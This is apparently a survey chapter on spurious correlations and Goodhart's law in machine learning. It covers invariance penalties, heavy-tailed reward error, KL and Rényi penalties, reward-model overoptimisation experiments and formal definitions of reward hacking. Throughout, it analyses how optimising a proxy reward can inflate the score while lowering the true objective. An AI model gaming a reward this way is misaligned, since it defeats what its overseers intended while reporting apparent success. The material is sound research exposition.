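Experts can also restrict which rules the model is able to learn. Convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, apply the same weights at every position, so they should recognise an object wherever it appears. This design enforces a symmetry exactly, regardless of the training data. An expert who chooses the wrong symmetry permanently removes information. For example, a network that treats rotated images as identical cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

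Small implementation details can undo a symmetry built into a model. Most convolutional networks surround an image with zeros to keep the output the same size. Lin, Weng and colleagues showed that networks can use these zeros to detect when a pixel is near the edge. In photographs of skin lesions, the lesion is usually in the middle, so a network learned to treat everything near the edge as healthy skin. Cropping the training images at random positions corrected this.

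A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of the relationship between an input and the prediction. For the pneumonia model, a doctor could require that predicted risk never fall when asthma is added to a patient's record. Designers can guarantee this by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the asthma input to the output, provided the activation functions never decrease. They can also encourage it with a penalty such as λ · max(0, −∂f/∂x)², which is positive only when the prediction f falls as the input x rises.

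The constraint prevents the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't determine how much asthma should raise the predicted risk. Asthma patients still do better in the data, so the best-fitting model that satisfies the constraint may ignore asthma, or pick up the same pattern from a related input such as asthma medication. The constraint would also be a mistake if the hospital wanted to forecast how many beds it will need under its current standard of care, because asthma patients do return less often.

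Physical laws usually enter as an extra loss term. Suppose that a network predicts the number of infected people, I(t), in the epidemic model from the previous section. Training can minimise

(error on observed case counts) + λ · average of [dI/dt − βI(S/N) + I/D]².

The expression in brackets is zero when the curve obeys the equation. Computing it requires no observations, so designers can also apply it to future dates to constrain the forecast. Alternatively, they can consider only exact solutions of the equation and fit β and D. If the equation is wrong, for example because people stay at home once cases rise, a large λ forces the forecast to be wrong too. Even a correct equation does not determine the forecast on its own, since both of the earlier epidemics obey it exactly but have very different peaks.

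Knowledge of physics can also guide explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by Talies and colleagues on locating cracks in materials, in which the target explanation comes from the calculated stress around the crack tip. They think explanation penalties are more likely to help when the target has a causal basis like this than when it is an outline that only looks sensible to people. Experts still have to encode the knowledge well, and poor encoding may have been the problem with the two-view penalty in KDD Cup 2008.

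### Why the direction of cause matters

Knowing which feature is spurious may not be enough to choose the right penalty. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a simple requirement. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a reviewer's rating. Let X(z) be the text that the reviewer would have written if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. The requirement, which they call counterfactual invariance, is that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

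f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Developers cannot check this requirement directly, because nobody can observe both versions of a review, but they can test for a statistical pattern that it implies. The pattern depends on what causes what.

Suppose first that the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the text. In an invented example, 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect predictor would reproduce these rates, so a penalty that pushed the predictions towards the same distribution for both genres would penalize correct predictions. The correct penalty compares predictions for comedies and horror films that have the same true rating.

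Now suppose that the input causes the label, as when readers decide whether a product review is helpful. Z is the sentiment of the review, which is linked to helpfulness only because books attract both more praise and more helpful votes than other products. Half of all reviews are well written, whatever their sentiment, and the ideal predictor uses only the quality of the writing. Say the chances of a helpful vote are as follows:

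| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90% | 70% |
| Badly written | 50% | 30% |

Among the reviews that readers marked helpful, 90/(90 + 50) = 64% of the positive ones and 70/(70 + 30) = 70% of the negative ones are well written. A penalty that compares reviews with the same label would therefore penalize the ideal predictor. Across all reviews, 50% of the positive ones and 50% of the negative ones are well written, so the simple comparison is correct here.

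Veitch and colleagues proved the general versions of these rules. In the second case, the comparison should again be within labels if the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and comes from how people selected the data instead of from a common cause. They used a standard measure of the distance between two distributions of predictions as the penalty.

In one experiment, BERT learned to predict ratings from clothing reviews in which the words "the" and "a" had been altered to carry a spurious signal. The label causes the text in this data, so the correct penalty is the within-label one. With that penalty, changing the signal flipped only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy was much lower. On reviews with a natural spurious link, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to that link than no penalty did.

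Unlike invariant risk minimisation, the method needs only one data environment, but the expert must know Z, have a measurement of it, and know how it came to be linked with the label. Passing the statistical test is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. If the intended features are correlated with Z, the penalty discards useful information. Similar choices arise when Z is the length of an answer and the predictor is a reward model.

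### Tests on large pretrained models

Developers now often take a large pretrained model, leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections for such classifiers on UrbanCars, a set of images with two shortcuts, the background and an object placed near the car. The features came from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One correction, PRISM, removes from the features whatever matches a written description of the shortcut.

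| Classifier on CLIP features | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.2% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, language model names the shortcuts | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, experts name both shortcuts correctly | 67.9% | 17.7% |

The language model was given only the class names, so it could predict the natural backgrounds of different cars but not the second object, which the dataset's makers had pasted in. Using the correct names for the shortcuts helped, but the result was still worse than with no correction. Mertia and colleagues think this is because the descriptions of the two shortcuts point in similar directions in CLIP's feature space, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. The drop in overall accuracy suggests that the correction also removed useful information.

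The paper's own method does not require anyone to name the spurious features. It finds pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together, and learns to push them apart. In 94.8% of the selected pairs, the images shared at least one shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2%. The method replaces expert knowledge with the assumption that this closeness comes mainly from spurious features. That assumption held for this dataset but need not hold for others.

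Results for language models are also mixed. *UNMASK* (2026) compared seven corrections on sentence pairs from a dataset called MNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for contradiction:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, BERT | Worst-group accuracy, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| LEACE, which erases the shortcut from the features | 35.2% | 71.3% |
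| SCER, the best method for BERT | 73.9% | 77.0% |

With BERT, two methods that used the right shortcut did far worse than ordinary training. RoBERTa started with a higher score and gained less from the best correction. The hardest group had only 87 examples, so each one was worth more than a percentage point of that group's score.

The worst-group score can mislead when developers steer a language model with written instructions instead of retraining it. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined a benchmark in which models label online comments as toxic or harmless. The usual score is a model's accuracy on the combination of group and label where it does worst. If that combination is toxic comments about one group, an instruction that makes the model answer "toxic" more often will raise the score, even if the model also flags many more harmless comments. On this benchmark, the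 score mostly tracked how often the model answered "toxic". Averaging the accuracy on toxic and harmless comments within each group, then taking the lowest average, reduces the gain from answering "toxic" more often.

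## When does selecting on an imperfect measure stop helping?

Selecting on an imperfect measure often works better than choosing at random. How long selection keeps helping depends on how the measure M comes to differ from the true objective G.

### Four mechanisms

In regressional Goodhart, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, M is G plus noise, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest players will be less exceptional at basketball than in height.

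In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge was built for, so its highest readings don't predict damage the way ordinary ones do.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, other people or programs with goals of their own exploit the measure. The usual example is a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

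Spurious features matter most in the causal and extremal cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates both with answer length. Padding an answer to raise its score is causal Goodhart. If length correlates with quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones, selecting for length eventually stops helping, which is extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart can arise from random noise alone, without a spurious feature. In the adversarial case, people can make a feature spurious. For example, a dead cobra was a sign of successful hunting until people started breeding cobras.

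Demski and Garrabrant think the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation pressure grows: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A measure that works well under light pressure may therefore fail under heavy pressure.

### The best of 100 candidates

In the regressional case, suppose that G and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected M of √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55.

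To find the expected G of a candidate with score m, multiply the score by G's share of the variance:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) = m/2.

The winner therefore has an expected G of about 1.77, compared with 0 for a candidate chosen at random. The measure overstates this gain by a factor of two. Selecting on G would give 2.51, and reaching that by selecting on M takes about 3,000 candidates instead of 100. In this model, adding candidates always raises the winner's expected G, but by less each time.

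Anyone who knows the two variances can halve every score to avoid disappointment, but the same candidate still wins. Knowing more about the error can change which candidate wins. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an error that is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. Knowing this removes nearly all the noise. A score of 11 almost certainly means that G is 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means that G is 2, so the candidate with the lower score is better.

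### When the error has heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Very large values are then rare but not negligible. As an invented example, keep G as before, but let the error always be at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x³. This error has a variance of only 0.75, so M correlates slightly better with G than it did with the normal error (0.76 instead of 0.71). The effect of selection is very different:

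| Candidates kept, by M | Average G, normal error | Average G, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best 31% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Best 9.5% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Best 2.8% | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Best 0.11% | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| Best 0.0001% | 3.51 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the top 0.11% of candidates score above 10. To score that high with an error of typical size, a candidate would need a G of 8 or 9, which practically never happens with a normal distribution. An error of about 10 occurs in roughly 1 in 1,000 candidates. So nearly all the candidates above 10 got there through a huge error, and because the error is independent of G, they are close to average on G.

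Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of G and its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's, the expected G of candidates above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and G has no upper limit, expected G instead rises without limit.

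The second result also requires the error to be independent of G. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, G is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when G is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Neither distribution has a heavy tail, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling candidates with large errors, so selection cannot push G above 1.

When the error may have a thick tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. That is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be very cautious. In the example above, it would keep 87% of candidates, although average G keeps rising until selection reaches roughly the top 10%.

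### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classified the outcomes by looking at the correlation between M and G among the top candidates. They called the effect weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, put more emphasis on what happens to G itself:

| Outcome | As selection on M becomes more extreme |
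|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G among the top candidates, and expected G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but expected G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum |

In the example with normal errors, G keeps rising even though M becomes less and less useful for ranking the top candidates against each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that this remains true when G and the error are correlated, provided the two are jointly normal and G varies more than the error.

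El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a simple case of weak Goodhart, in which G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Once the selection threshold is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the average G of the selected candidates, so the extra selection neither helps nor does harm.

The two classifications differ on independent heavy-tailed errors. In the table of invented results, expected G falls from 1.28 to nearly 0, so M and G are negatively correlated among the top candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would therefore call this case strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak because G returns to its average, not its minimum.

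For G to fall below average, large errors must be more common where G is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which G cannot be negative and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when G is close to zero. Selecting on M then drives G towards zero. In this example G falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail does not always indicate how dangerous selection is.

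Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems, because the milder outcomes require narrow conditions. They add that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Their case rests on argument rather than measurement. The mathematical results show that a good overall correlation is weak evidence about the extremes, but they don't show which kind of error real systems have.

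### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Developers often limit optimisation by charging a policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training maximises

E[M] − β × D_KL(π‖π₀), where D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the new policy produces output y, the sum covers all possible outputs, and β sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hope that the reward model is accurate for outputs like those it was trained on, so that a policy close to the reference policy will avoid the reward model's worst errors. Picking the best of n outputs also shifts the output distribution away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

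Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when M has a heavy tail under the reference policy. The KL divergence is an average over what the new policy does, so a large change in a very rare output costs little. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, as it was for the error above. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. A new policy could produce such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise expected M by more than 10 for a KL divergence of only 0.15. Aiming for even more extreme scores costs still less:

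| Extreme outputs | How often the new policy produces them | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Scores above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Both policies raise expected M by about the same amount. The second leaves 99.999% of outputs unchanged, so G hardly changes if it has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If scores are normally distributed, achieving the same gain in M this way requires a larger KL divergence from the original policy as the high-scoring outputs become rarer.

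The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed on text written by a chat model. The team then searched for sequences of tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward for a KL divergence of about 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so they couldn't rule out heavier tails.

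The last column of the table shows another charge, the Rényi divergence:

D_a(π‖π₀) = 1/(a − 1) × log Σ π₀(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^a,

where the order a is greater than 1. As a approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. With a higher order, the probability ratio counts for more, so making a one-in-a-billion output common is expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using it in place of KL. They proved that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far expected M can rise, for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that does not include power laws such as 1/x³. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy but doesn't promise any gain in G.

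To test the penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for G. They made the small model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They found a similar difference with unaltered scores when they trained a policy to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scored highly.

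These results are encouraging, but the heavy tails in the main experiment were artificial, created by raising the scores to a power. This left the order of the scores unchanged, so picking the best of n outputs would have selected the same outputs with the original scores. Every run also used the same β, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a stronger penalty rather than from its different form.

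A more direct safeguard is to cap how much more likely any output may become. Demski and Garrabrant describe one version, the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, so no output becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. If M overstates G by at most c on average under the trusted distribution, it overstates G by at most c/f on average for the quantiliser. Taking the top 1% can therefore multiply the expected error by at most 100. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, also lists capping these ratios as a method that still gives a positive result under heavy-tailed error. Someone still has to supply a trustworthy distribution and decide how much error is acceptable.

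### Measuring overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that most later work builds on. Measuring G with human judgements would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to compare pairs of answers from a language model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

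The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

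Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best of n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warned this might depend on their training settings.

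If the error were independent normal noise, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation. Having found reward models to be light-tailed, they suspect that the errors depend on quality. Answers that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike.

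The experiment's biggest limitation is that it measures how a small proxy model's judgements diverge from those of a larger gold-standard model, but not how the gold-standard model's judgements diverge from what people want. The proxies and the gold-standard model also had the same architecture, and their errors may have been correlated in ways that would not carry over to human judges.

Later studies have mostly kept this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the amount of preference data and the permitted KL divergence jointly limit the gain. For N comparisons and a KL limit of K, they found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

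√min(log N, K).

The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 calculation. The best of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and N comparisons can provide information about at most 2N answers. Once K exceeds about log N, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising K by only about 2.3. The formula fitted the measurements better than linear or square-root growth in N, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

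*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends the approach to reward models that are text-generating language models. The highest gold rating rose with the size of both the policy and the reward model. But the fit uses six coefficients for only 16 combinations of settings, and there were no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

Selecting on an imperfect measure does not always help at first and then hurt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that work by Khalaf and colleagues distinguishes four patterns, each under its own conditions: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the same work as showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among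 outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also gives a simple example of a harmless error. If M is always exactly G plus 5, the measure is wrong everywhere, but selecting on it is as good as selecting on G.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a reference policy to define reward hacking. They start from how designers choose proxies. For example, a designer who wants to reduce commuting times might reward a group of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers.

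They therefore call M a correlated proxy if r, its correlation with G, is positive across the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. M and G can still differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy leaves G lower than it was under the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes cases where the score was never a sensible proxy. Using the reference policy as the threshold means that a mediocre policy is not hacking if it still does better than the reference.

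Laidlaw and colleagues then proved that the proxy reward, minus a suitable penalty for moving away from the reference policy, gives a guaranteed minimum improvement in G. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1,

which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2: that divergence equals log(1 + χ²). They apply it to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because a small change in action can have large consequences. A car that takes one different turning may spend the rest of its journey on roads that the reference policy never uses.

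A short calculation shows why this divergence is useful. Measure gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, and suppose that the new policy raises M by m. The gain in G is then at least

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

The first term is the part of G that moves with M, and the second is the most that the rest of G could fall. Two policies with the same proxy score can carry very different risks, depending on χ². Suppose that r is 0.8 and m is 1. If χ² is 1, the smallest value that allows m = 1, G must rise by 0.8. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed gain is only 0.2. If χ² is 5, G could fall by as much as 0.4.

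Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and on a language model trained from human feedback. Penalising the situations reached gave a higher G than penalising actions alone in all of these environments. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive than KL penalties to the chosen strength, and often gave a higher G. In practice, the method uses a second neural network to estimate the divergence. Designers also need some idea of r to choose the penalty's strength, because a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. They can estimate r by having experts judge G on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but they cannot learn from that sample what M rewards in situations the reference policy never reaches.

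## What happens to things the objective leaves out?

The selection models in the previous section treat the gap between M and G as an error that varies from one candidate to the next. Designers often know more specifically that M includes only some of the things they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that people value. G rises with every attribute. M rises with the attributes it includes and does not depend on the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if its cost C(s) is at most zero, and C rises with every attribute.

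Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser settles where M is as high as possible, every attribute that M omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, lowering it slightly would leave M unchanged and free some resources. Spending those resources on an attribute that M includes would raise M, so M could not have been at its maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. G is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so M includes only the first two attributes. With an invented starting point and floors of zero, optimisation could go like this:

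| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| M at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement is worthwhile at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. Later, the system gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small further gains.

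The result depends on attributes competing for resources, so that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees something M can use. If lowering an attribute frees nothing useful to M, the optimiser gains nothing by lowering it.

### When the omission does harm

A state with every unmentioned attribute at its floor is not necessarily bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that for any chosen level of G, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or takes G below that level. They prove that under this condition G eventually falls below any chosen level, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

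In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tests this account on a small example. People care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and G = x + y. Only happiness is easy to measure, so M = x. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither x nor y is negative. G is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, which makes G about 6.64. M is highest when y is 0. Then 2ʸ = 1, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 and G is also about 4.25.

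Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The middle column below assumes that the optimiser uses up any spare resources on x before it starts to cut y.

| Starting state (x, y) | G at the start | G when spare resources run out | G when M is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The last stretch, from (2, 2), loses two units of beauty and gains only a quarter of a unit of happiness, but the world still ends up slightly better than it began.

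Neth concludes that compactness is too weak in one way. It holds in this example, but optimising M from (2, 2) does not leave people worse off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, G would end at about −5.7. The theorem guarantees harm only when such lower limits are low enough, which may not be the case in practice.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every G that has a limit on how bad things can get. For example, if G is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y, compactness fails because G always lies between 0 and 1. But this G ranks every state as before, so optimising x from (3, 3) still leads to a worse state.

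Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where G is at its maximum, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Maximising M then cannot also maximise G.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today. Maximising M then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

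Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance. Only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty scores above 4.25.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the earlier theorem already shows that the attribute will end at its floor. But people can often judge whether it holds without measuring G. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members may not know how to weigh quantity against significance, but they can be confident that no number of insignificant papers would be better than what they produce now.

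Neth also notes that the floor theorem requires M to rise with the attributes it mentions but does not require G to depend on them. The theorem therefore covers some spurious features. Suppose readers care only about accuracy, a grader rewards only length, and checking facts and writing more compete for the same time. Maximising the grade then drives accuracy to its floor.

### When tasks help or hinder each other

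Economists had studied a similar problem in how people are paid, without assuming that everything competes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is teachers' pay. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests didn't measure.

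Suppose that a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and that only the first affects test scores. Pay is a fixed sum plus α times the score. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. r measures the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² measures the noise in the test scores.

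If the teacher does not mind risk and B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus rate depends only on C₁₂/C₂₂. When the tasks do not affect each other, this ratio is 0 and the best rate is 1. When the ratio is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best rate falls to 0.5. When it is −0.5, teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so the rate should rise to 1.5. If a measure leaves something out, the incentive should therefore be weaker in some jobs and stronger in others. A designer has to know how the tasks interact, which test scores alone do not show.

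Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor can move effort freely between the two, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such default behaviour, so a constant reward would not direct it towards anything useful.

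Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, or forbid some competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast-food chains that fits their theory. In these chains, franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. They argue that a manager with a large bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else.

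### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is incomplete but safe to optimise by any means. Skalse, Howe and colleagues formalise this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy M and a true objective G hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that M is higher for π′ but G is higher for π. If no such pair of policies exists, raising M can never lower G.

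They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. G gives one point for each clean room. One proxy counts the attic and bedroom, and another counts only the attic. There are eight possible policies:

| Rooms cleaned | G | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
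| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two-room proxy never reverses G's ranking of two policies. The attic-only proxy reverses it once, by ranking the attic alone (G = 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (G = 2).

Even the two-room proxy does not make the robot clean the kitchen, because cleaning any two rooms already earns the maximum score. The proxy guarantees only that a rise in M never comes with a fall in G. This guarantee also depends on the rooms' values. If the kitchen were worth 3 points, the attic 1, and the bedroom 1.5, a proxy that counted all three rooms equally would be hackable, since it would give a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 points) than to cleaning the kitchen alone.

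The guarantee no longer holds once the robot may act at random. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the two-room proxy and 1 on G. A policy that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.1 on both.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If every policy is allowed, including ones that act randomly, M and G are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This remains true when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on M. But with a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two of the policies behave differently.

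This standard is demanding because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever move between them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a system learning to wash dishes. Some policy might wash dishes badly and solve climate change, but the system should not be expected to find it. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not show that any particular proxy will fail.

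### The geometry of a wrong reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe what happens as optimisation pressure increases. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These weighted frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so every reward function has a direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

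If M and G point in different directions, some small change to a policy inside the solid raises one and lowers the other. This is the main idea behind the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. But training won't necessarily make such a change. When the angle between M and G is less than 90°, moving straight in M's direction also raises G.

When the optimiser reaches the edge of the solid, it can no longer go straight on, so it slides along a face in whatever direction still raises M. If that direction is more than 90° from G's, G falls. Each further face turns the path further from M's direction, so the risk to G grows as training continues.

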